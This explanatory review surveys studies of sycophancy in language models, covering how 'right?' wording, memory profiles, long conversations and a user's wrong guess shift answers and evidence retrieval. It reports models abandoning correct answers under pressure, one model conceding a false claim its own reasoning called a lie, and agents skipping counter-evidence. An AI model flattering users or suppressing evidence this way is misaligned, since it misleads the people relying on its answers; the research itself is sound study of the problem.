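| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In every wording, nearly all the models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of the reason is that agreeing with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" commits a model to less, and it can say yes to both names without contradicting itself. That explanation fits "I should go with Luna, maybe?" less well, but agreement there was still 21 points higher than with "right?".

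The effect of "right?" has reversed over time. With the first wording, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same newer models agreed more when the user plainly stated a choice. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. In GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on". Both forms reveal what the user wants to hear, so newer models seem to react against the wording of "right?" rather than against leading questions in general.

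The measured effect of adding "right?" depends on how the neutral question is worded. The average effect was −7 points with the first neutral wording, −1 with the second and −17 with the third, mainly because the neutral questions themselves drew different amounts of agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to only 2 per cent of neutral questions that named both options, so adding "right?" could hardly lower its agreement. With "Should I go with", its agreement fell from 59 to 8 per cent. Testing whether a model has become less sycophantic therefore requires the same neutral wording before and after, and preferably several such wordings.

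Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of presenting an opinion on questions that have a right answer. They gave 14 open models more than 42,000 questions, each with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The wording with by far the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28. Attributing the wrong answer to "an expert in this area" had the next largest effect, a drop of 0.16.

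The result for "we" is hard to interpret, as Seo and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model told what "we" think and then asked what "we" think can answer X by repeating what it was told. The other results are easier to interpret. Opinions had the least influence when users said they were not very sure. Naming ChatGPT as the source was less persuasive than naming a person or an article. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.02 when users claimed expertise, said they would evaluate the reply, or pressured the model to be right.

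Confidence therefore made users more persuasive in this study and less persuasive in Parikh's. Different models can't fully explain this, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and in Parikh's it agreed with "maybe?" 42 points more often than with "right?". The difference in questions probably explains more. On a quiz question, certainty suggests that the user knows the answer. A cat's name has no correct answer to know, so "right?" adds pressure without evidence.

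### What preference training rewards

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them and developers train models on those preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three collections of human choices between replies: HH-RLHF, from paid workers acting as users; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a website that compares models; and Community Alignment, from people in five countries. For each pair, they recorded whether the chosen reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

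| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People have a modest preference for agreement, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. Only Chatbot Arena shows a strong preference for endorsing invalid moral claims. These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery. They do not rule out preference training as a cause of the echoing, since a model rewarded mostly for agreeing with true claims could still learn to agree in general. The researchers analysed people's choices without training a model on them, so they could not test this.

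They did train models to test another possible cause. Developers often let one language model grade another's replies according to written criteria, and criteria for an admirable quality can reward agreement by accident. For example, the criteria a model wrote for "social harmony" favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 such qualities and trained a small Llama model on each, once with criteria that promoted the quality and once with criteria for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the first set and 36.9 per cent with the second. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

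That experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it contributes to commercial models. The researchers chose qualities likely to produce the effect. Among 20 qualities chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

Parikh's tests of four openly documented training programmes suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage affects how readily a model adopts a user's view. None of the models preferred "maybe?" to "right?" after that stage, but all of them did by the end of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference rose from 19 to 42 points during the stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected replies. None of the four programmes produced the resistance to "right?" found in newer commercial models.

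Information about the user, given with the question, can make a model agree more readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed for that kind of person. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The official's assistant might therefore lean towards the views of a user known to criticise tutoring schemes, even if the request is neutral.

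### Agreement and praise inside the model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tested whether agreement and praise come from the same internal process, as they might if preference training simply taught models to please. The researchers examined the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. For each behaviour, they averaged these lists over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

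In Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had almost the same direction in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed largely separate from both throughout, with a similarity below 0.2. Other model families showed a similar pattern. Altering one direction mostly changed only that behaviour, which is stronger evidence of separate processes than the similarity measurements are.

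Because praise is separate from agreement, an assistant that has stopped praising its user may be just as ready to accept their mistakes. The split between genuine and sycophantic agreement is harder to interpret. The tests used sums and simple facts that the model knew, and genuine agreement always meant repeating a true statement, while sycophantic agreement meant repeating a false one. The later layers may therefore be separating truth from falsehood more than honesty from deference. The researchers leave the link with honesty open.

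### When giving way is reasonable

Since a user's opinion can count as evidence, a model may be right to adopt it, depending on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose that a question has eleven plausible answers and that users are right half the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. A model is 90 per cent sure of answer A and gives each of the others a 1 per cent chance. The user says B. The relative weights are now:

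A: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

B: 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

A is still nine times as likely, so the model should keep its answer. If it had given A a probability of only 30 per cent, and each alternative 7 per cent, the weights would be 0.015 for A and 0.035 for B, and it should switch to B. A sensible model would therefore adopt the view stated in the question only when its confidence in its own answer is low.

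Seo and colleagues' results partly fit this. Averaged over topics, a wrong opinion from the user made models abandon 19.5 per cent of their correct answers, while a correct opinion led them to fix 52.8 per cent of their wrong ones. Models also adopted the user's opinion more often on harder questions. In geography, wrong opinions overturned 43 per cent of correct answers on the hardest questions and 11 per cent on the easiest. Some of these changes are neither updating nor sycophancy, since models also dropped 4.5 per cent of their correct answers after the user had suggested the same correct answer.

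A model has even more reason to agree with the user on personal decisions. Someone who has chosen a name for their cat has given good evidence of which name suits them, so Parikh's 24-point rise is not clearly a fault.

But a model that was weighing evidence would also give more weight to better sources, and the results don't fit this well. In Seo and colleagues' study, it made almost no difference whether users said they were experts in the subject or said they were not. In Parikh's study, agreement fell when the user wrote "right?" and rose when they wrote "I've settled on", although both phrases revealed the same preference.

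## Does a view stated early in a conversation shape later answers?

A view stated early in a conversation can shape later answers, especially if the model has endorsed it in a reply or a memory feature has stored it. Researchers have hardly tested whether a single remark loses its influence as more text follows. Experiments on longer conversations mostly measure how answers change as the history builds up or the user keeps disagreeing.

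Suppose an official tells an assistant on Monday that a tutoring scheme is a failure, uses the assistant for emails and budgets all week, and on Friday uploads an evaluation of the scheme with a neutral request. Monday's remark may still be in the input, many thousands of tokens back. We learn little about this case from tests that present the opinion and the question together.

### Two weeks of real conversation

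Jain and colleagues collected real conversation histories from 38 students at 11 American colleges. For two weeks, each student took their everyday chatbot questions to GPT 4.1 Mini in one continuous conversation. The students averaged 90 queries over 10 different days. The conversations averaged 34,416 tokens and ranged from about 4,400 to about 116,000.

The researchers then tested whether this history made five models more agreeable when giving personal advice. They chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all ten writers to be in the wrong. The researchers shortened each post into a question ending in "Was I wrong?" or similar. In one, the user had taken non-vegan dishes to a vegan friend's dinner. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

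Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context: the student's real conversation, a memory profile and a synthetic conversation. The memory profile summarized the student's personality in at most 20 sentences, based on the real conversation. The synthetic conversation was as long as the real one but contained unrelated exchanges about facts and writing tasks. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

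| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (n.s.) | +2.1 (n.s.) | +32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |

Memory profiles had the largest effects, although they were far shorter than the conversations. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to base its reply on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly.

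Three of the five models also became more agreeable after a synthetic conversation, which contained nothing about the user and so is a useful control. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Ashia Wilson, one of the researchers, says of the changes: "It really depends on the context itself." For GPT 4.1 Mini, a real conversation had no more effect than a synthetic one. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly after a real conversation, but this may be because two opposing effects offset each other. It became less agreeable after a synthetic conversation, and it was more than 10 points more agreeable after a real conversation than after a synthetic one of the same length.

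The study shows that a conversation history can make a model more agreeable in general. The conversations contained no planted views about any of the ten problems, so the study does not show that a particular early opinion carries over to a later question.

### The sample and the judge

GPT-4o judged which replies were sycophantic. In a check on 300 replies, it matched the majority of three human readers 81.5 per cent of the time, while the readers matched one another 75.2 per cent of the time. Many replies include phrases like "you weren't wrong, but", which makes them hard to classify. The check covered replies with no context and with real conversations, but not replies with memory profiles, which gave the largest results in the study.

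Some of the shortened posts also hardly describe a fault. One user wanted quiet at home after work, and another wanted to leave a Super Bowl party once the result was clear. The rates without context may therefore overstate sycophancy. This matters less for the changes between conditions, because every condition used the same questions.

The sample of 38 was too small to show which conversation topics mattered. The published changes for real conversations and memory profiles strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression adjusts separately for men and liberals. None of the adjustments was significant, and averaging over all 38 people gives similar results for most models. But for GPT 5.1 with a memory profile, the average is an increase of about 6 points, and an alternative regression in the appendix finds a significant increase of 5.8.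 Memory profiles affected GPT 5.1 much less than Claude or Gemini, but they may still have had a small effect.

### Mirroring a user's politics

Jain and colleagues also tested perspective sycophancy, the tendency to explain things from the user's political viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with access to the student's conversation and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views.

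The effect of the conversation depended on whether it revealed the student's politics. Giving the models access to it made no significant difference by itself. The models also guessed each student's political views, and the students graded the guesses. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of students and Claude's for 45 per cent. Explanations written with the conversation scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model had declined to guess.

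Generous raters could explain part of this, because the regression does not adjust for students who gave high marks to both guesses and explanations. But generosity alone would not explain why the change from the explanation without the conversation to the one with it also tended to be more favourable when the guess was accurate.

A week of emails about budgets might make the official's assistant slightly more agreeable without giving it a view to echo, whereas a week of complaints about tutoring schemes would give it one.

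### Talking and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers to the same question, termed "stated beliefs", before and after it debated another model or read a text. The model chose between two opposing statements and, in some tests, also rated its agreement from 0 to 100.

The researchers also tested the model's actions by giving it a task and a choice of software tools, each of which implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which side each action favoured.

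In each debate, two models from different developers argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas. In the reading test, models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and actions that changed.

| Model | Beliefs after debate | Actions after debate | Beliefs after reading | Actions after reading |
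|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

All four models tested on both talking and reading changed more after talking. GPT-5 changed even more, in 72.7 per cent of cases, when the other model set out to persuade it with relevant facts. But the comparison is imperfect because the debates and the reading used different questions. For each safety request, one model had accepted and the other had refused, which left plenty of room for one of them to change. A debate opponent, unlike a book, can also respond to the model's arguments.

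Grok 4 showed the largest change after reading, at 27.2 per cent, but the net political movement was smaller. The share of conservative answers fell by 15.2 percentage points after progressive texts and rose by 2.2 after conservative ones. The main results also do not control for how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice with nothing in between.

Longer exposure had mixed effects. In conversations of two to ten rounds, models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. When models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens, the effect of conservative texts generally grew with length, whereas progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

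Geng and colleagues argue that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. In a smaller test with ten survey questions, reading conservative works changed 90 per cent of Grok 4's answers, and the figure was the same after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. This supports their argument, but the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7 per cent of answers, and the top 200 alone changed 90 per cent. Either the framing or the relevant sentences seems to be enough to change most answers, at least for this model.

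These changes may not be sycophancy, because the other party was a model making arguments, not a user stating an opinion. The finding that actions can also change is more relevant to the official, because an assistant that has spent an hour discussing the scheme's failings might choose different searches or files even when asked for a neutral analysis.

### When the user keeps disagreeing

Another group of tests measures how long a model holds a position under repeated pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) describes SYCON-Bench, which tested 17 models on 500 scripted conversations of five turns each. Its main measure, Turn of Flip, is roughly the number of turns for which a model keeps the expected position, up to five. A second measure counts how often the model changes sides.

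Results depended heavily on the kind of conversation. GPT-4o scored 4.67 in debates, where the researchers assigned it a side and the user only repeated "I do not agree with your argument". It scored 2.92 when the user's question contained a false assumption and 1.23 when it contained a stereotype. The debates test how the model responds to pressure without evidence, but defending an assigned side is easier than noticing a hidden assumption. A low score on the other two tasks can mean the model missed the problem in its first reply, before the user applied any pressure.

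*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates those early failures from later ones and extends the conversation to 25 turns. Another model plays a confident, mistaken user who is never persuaded and adapts each objection to the tested model's last reply. A conversation has "collapsed" once the tested model asserts the false claim as its own. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

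| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Between 2 and 8 points of the false-fact figures come from models that did not give the correct answer in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge and could have favoured its own replies, although a human reader agreed with 88 of its verdicts in a sample of 100.

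In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that traffic lights use sensors that weigh cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in at turn 12, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed cases where a model gave in. A model can therefore adopt the user's view in its reply while still working out the right answer. Nobody has tested whether it would return to that answer once the user changed the subject.

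In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use conversations of five user messages and five replies, which are shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn argument with a chatbot. They also try not to penalise empathy. In their main example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, believes it was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A good reply can acknowledge the frustration while saying there is no evidence yet that the colleague did it on purpose.

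FIGS therefore scores sycophancy separately from what it calls calibrated validation, which is accurately acknowledging what the user feels and has shared. Unlike SYCON-Bench, it also doesn't penalize a model for changing its position when the user supplies new evidence, such as a message in which the colleague admits to the delay.

With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models Pulipaka and colleagues tested showed sycophancy in 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. Grok 4.6 failed on empathy in 26.4 per cent of the conversations designed to test it, while the other seven models failed in at most 5.5 per cent. Testing only for sycophancy would not have shown that Grok 4.6's low rate came with more coldness.

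These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. They found that 94 per cent of the sycophantic passages came after the first reply and conclude that sycophancy builds over turns, but an even spread across the five replies would give 80 per cent. The increase is real, but it reflects repeated pressure more than the passage of time, because the simulated user tends to press harder as the conversation goes on.

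### Does a single remark fade?

In most of these tests, the user keeps repeating the view. To find out whether a single remark fades, an experimenter would state it once, add a varying amount of neutral conversation and then ask the question. In the official's case, the effect of the remark at a distance of d tokens would be:

E(d) = P(reply omits the page-70 result | "failed", d) − P(reply omits the page-70 result | "worked", d)

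If E(d) shrinks towards zero as d grows, the remark's influence fades. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind for opinions, and few that come close. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), existing sycophancy benchmarks each use a fixed number of turns rather than varying it. Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the conversation or reading, and list persistence and decay as questions for future work.

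Related findings are mixed. Information at the start of the input loses its advantage when the context window is nearly full, so an opening remark might also lose influence in a very long conversation. But that result comes from facts the model needed for its answer, and the effect may differ for opinions.

Shapira and colleagues found that models adopt claims from their context whether or not the prompt presents them as the user's own belief, even when the models are no longer acting directly as the user's assistant. An early claim might therefore keep its influence after the conversation has moved on, because it is still in the input. But when a source described as reliable contradicted the user in the same prompt, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. A clear statement in the evaluation could thus outweigh Monday's remark if the model uses it.

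In the closest experiment on length, *The Behavioral Ratchet*, Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models with context windows of 32,000 tokens. A longer history increased sycophancy in small models, with about 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but made little difference in models with 24 billion or more. The content of the history mattered in all six. Sycophancy was about twice as high when the assistant had previously agreed with the user as when it had corrected them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) notes that content had a much larger effect than length. But Prasad varied the history as a whole rather than moving one opinion further back.

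### When the model's own replies repeat the view

An early view could also persist because the model endorsed it, so that the input contains two statements of it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with artificial conversations of up to four messages from each side. The user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, and the model later answers a multiple-choice question where that belief would lead it to the wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the percentage of answers that were right without the earlier conversation and switched to the user's mistake when it was included.

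When the model had the whole conversation, the rate on moral questions was 15.5 per cent if the assistant had supported the belief and 5.3 per cent if it had challenged it. On science and medicine, the rates were 2.8 and 1.0 per cent. If the user had accepted the assistant's correction, the rate on moral questions was 0.9 per cent. The user began with the same kind of mistake each time, so much of the difference came from the rest of the conversation.

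Other studies also suggest that repeating a view strengthens its effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found higher sycophancy in three models when the user expressed an opinion over several rounds rather than in one. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding by Fanous and colleagues that a model which has given in to a user often keeps agreeing in later turns. The user in that study kept objecting, so the finding does not show that the model would keep agreeing once the objections stopped.

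If the assistant replied to Monday's remark with "Yes, the scheme clearly struggled", Friday's input would include that sentence as well. A reply that asked for the evidence would probably do less to reinforce the view in later answers.

### When a memory profile carries the view

A memory feature largely removes the distance between an old remark and a new question. It extracts short notes from past conversations and places them in the input of a new one, so a remark from months ago can appear just before today's question. Bensal and colleagues compared three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with giving the model the full conversation. The table shows GPT-5.2's sycophancy rates.

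| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens, but these misled the model far more than the full conversation they came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on these questions rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

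The main reason seems to be that memory systems mostly record what the user said, so their notes keep the mistaken belief and can lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the moral rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the belief (43.7 per cent) or challenged it (42.1 per cent). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rate was 24.8 per cent when the assistant had supported the belief and 15.7 per cent when it had challenged it. The wording around the notes also contributed. When the researchers put the full conversation into the prompt normally used for memories, the moral rate was 21.4 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent in a minimal prompt.

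The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. *PersistBench* (2026) reports a median failure rate above 90 per cent across 18 models for sycophancy caused by stored memories, far above the rates for GPT-5.2. These rates don't estimate how often memory misleads people in everyday use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests a model's judgement in ignoring, limiting, updating or using a memory as the situation requires.

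Memory helped when the user's stored belief was correct. Notes from Mem0 and MemOS then led the model to fix about 87 per cent of the moral questions it had previously got wrong, compared with 72 per cent for the full conversation. Users could also undo much of the damage by openly changing their minds. When the user accepted the assistant's correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. An official who no longer thinks the scheme failed should therefore tell the assistant, because a note of Monday's opinion may otherwise reappear beside every later question about tutoring.

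## Does a user's view change which evidence a model picks out of documents?

A user's view can change which evidence a model picks out, although some models resist it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had the user suggest a wrong answer. Two OpenAI models then became far less likely to find the documents that contradicted it, while Claude Opus 5 found them about as often as before. Evidence selection is this choice of what to retrieve, read, cite or leave out. It matters to the official because a reply can leave out page 70 even when every sentence in it is accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count such an omission as a form of agreement.

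### Three things a model can confirm

A one-sided selection of evidence can have causes other than the user's view. The assistant might favour evidence that fits the official's remark, a conclusion it has already written, or something it learned in training, such as that tutoring usually helps pupils. Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for all three. Reversing the official's remark would show only the remark's influence, so the other two need separate tests.

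Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested the influence of training. They asked eight models questions without any documents and kept only the answers the models held to consistently. For each answer, they had ChatGPT write a coherent passage in favour of a different one, such as the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. In the cases where GPT-4 took a side, it kept its answer 8.9 per cent of the time when it saw two passages against the answer and none for it, and 65.4 per cent of the time when it saw one for and one against.

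The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias, but ChatGPT kept its answer in only 43.0 per cent of cases when it was given one passage on each side. Preferring a trained answer to an invented passage is good judgement when the trained answer is right, but this is a weak defence of GPT-4, whose unaided answers to these questions were wrong nearly half the time.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, looked at a model's loyalty to its own earlier answer. They gave nine models chains of rules that hold by default but allow exceptions, much as birds fly but penguins do not. The names were nonsense words, so training offered no help. The researchers then revealed one new fact at a time and asked after each whether a certain conclusion still held. They compared two situations in which the model had just endorsed the conclusion:

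bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the conclusion − accuracy when it defeats the conclusion

On this kind of puzzle, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 93.5 percentage points. When a fact defeated its conclusion, it answered correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points when it answered directly and less than 1 point when it reasoned first. GPT-5-mini also reasons, but it had a gap of 67 points. Across this and a second kind of puzzle, 17 of the 19 gaps that Sadhu and colleagues could test were statistically significant, although one of the 17 was under a point.

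Some models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening, yet gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3 per cent of them. A model could similarly label page 70 as weakening the case against the scheme and still give the official the answer that the scheme failed.

The gap could have a simpler explanation than loyalty, because a model that always repeats its last answer scores 100 per cent on supporting facts and 0 on defeating ones, whether or not it has followed the puzzle. The labels also depended on question order. When the researchers asked about the new fact's effect before asking for the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at spotting a weakening fact fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent.

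Whether the earlier answer is the model's own also seems to matter little. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions with a worked answer already in the prompt. A correct worked answer protected the model against a misleading note, whether Ni presented the answer as the model's own or as another participant's. But a wrong worked answer made the model harder to correct. A short note with the right answer corrected 80 per cent of the model's mistakes when the wrong worked answer was absent and 23 per cent when it was present.

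Xiao and Yu found something similar in search. They gave nine models a record of ten unsuccessful searches, and eight were then less likely to change strategy than after an equally long neutral record. Attributing the searches to a previous assistant made no detectable difference. An early conclusion therefore seems to influence a model because its text is in the input. If so, a colleague's draft verdict on the tutoring scheme, pasted into the input, could influence the assistant as much as a verdict it wrote itself.

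### A wrong guess and a balanced set of documents

To test how a user's guess influences search, Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 200 small collections of invented documents, each with a question. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In its collection, three first-hand records from the time name the right author, three later records name a wrong one, and the rest are irrelevant. The typical document is only 17 or 18 words long.

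The model searched by keyword, got back up to three titles with short extracts, and chose which documents to open in full. After eight searches or openings, it had to answer. In the plain version, the user only asked the question. In other versions, the user also suggested the wrong author, suggested the right one, or admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. In another, the model had to state its own guess before searching.

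Because the researchers knew which side each document supported, they could tell at which step the model failed. It might fail to retrieve any document that named the right author, retrieve one without opening it, or open one and still answer incorrectly. The table shows the fall in percentage points from the plain version to the version with a wrong guess from the user, so a negative number is a rise.

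| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Retrieving |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Retrieving |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Using |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Using |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Using |
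| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | None detected |

When the user offered a wrong guess, the share of collections in which GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved counter-evidence fell from 76 to 20.5 per cent. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the evidence but opened it in only 25.5 per cent of the collections, down from 58 per cent. GLM-5 opened it almost as often as it did without a guess, but among the runs in which it had opened counter-evidence, the share that ended with the wrong author rose from 1 to 25 per cent. Xiao and Yu also tested Claude Fable 5 but left it out of this comparison because it returned too many empty replies.

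An assistant searching a folder of evaluations could go wrong in the same ways. It might search only for "tutoring scheme failure", skip the favourable chapter when it appears in the search results, or read the chapter and discount it. The official could find a missing search or an unopened chapter by checking a log of the assistant's searches and opened pages, but could not tell from the log why the assistant discounted something it had read.

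### Echoed words and trust in the user

The search tool may partly explain the retrieval failures. Luna included the wrong author's name in 79 per cent of its searches after the user had suggested it, compared with 14 per cent in the plain version. The tool ranked documents by matching words, and the researchers had deliberately given the two sides different vocabularies, so searching for the suggested name brought up documents that favoured it. Searching for a name is also a natural way to check it, so a model could retrieve one-sided evidence without preferring that side. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether a search was slanted or echoed the user's words.

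A search tool that matched meaning instead of words might have returned both sides. But real documents can also describe success and failure in different terms, and no search tool is likely to find a table of reading scores when the query is "poor attendance".

Wording that matches the question can also influence a model after it has received the documents. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave older models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models' answers agreed with a passage more often when the researchers added an opening line saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references had little effect or made the passage less persuasive. The study did not vary the user's opinion, but its result suggests that passages close to the official's wording could gain an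 undeserved advantage.

Trust in the user is another possible explanation. Xiao and Yu say that their results are compatible with confirmation bias, sycophancy or simple trust, and the results for correct guesses show why. When the user suggested the right author, accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 30.5 points, with the largest rise in Luna. If p is the proportion of users who guess correctly, Luna breaks even when:

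30.5p = 43.5(1 − p)

p = 43.5 / 74 ≈ 0.59

Users' guesses would therefore help Luna overall if they were right more than 59 per cent of the time. That makes a guess worth taking seriously, but it is a poor reason to skip the counter-evidence, because the user had asked for a check and the documents contained the answer.

Models' own guesses had smaller effects, from a 6.0-point fall in accuracy to a 9.5-point rise. Only that rise, in GLM-5, was statistically significant. The people in the documents were invented, so a model guessing before it searched would presumably seldom name the wrong author that the later records supported. The smaller effects therefore don't show that models are better at doubting themselves than at doubting users.

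### Telling a model to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six of the models, always with a wrong guess from the user. One was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering, and the other was to open at least one source for each answer it had seen. The table shows the changes relative to no instruction, in percentage points.

| Model | Search against: opened counter-evidence | Search against: accuracy | Open both sides: opened counter-evidence | Open both sides: accuracy |
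|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

In every model that benefited, the instruction to search for evidence against its hypothesis worked better than the instruction to open a source for each answer "you have seen". The second instruction cannot help much if the search has turned up only one answer. When told to search against its hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost because of the wrong guess.

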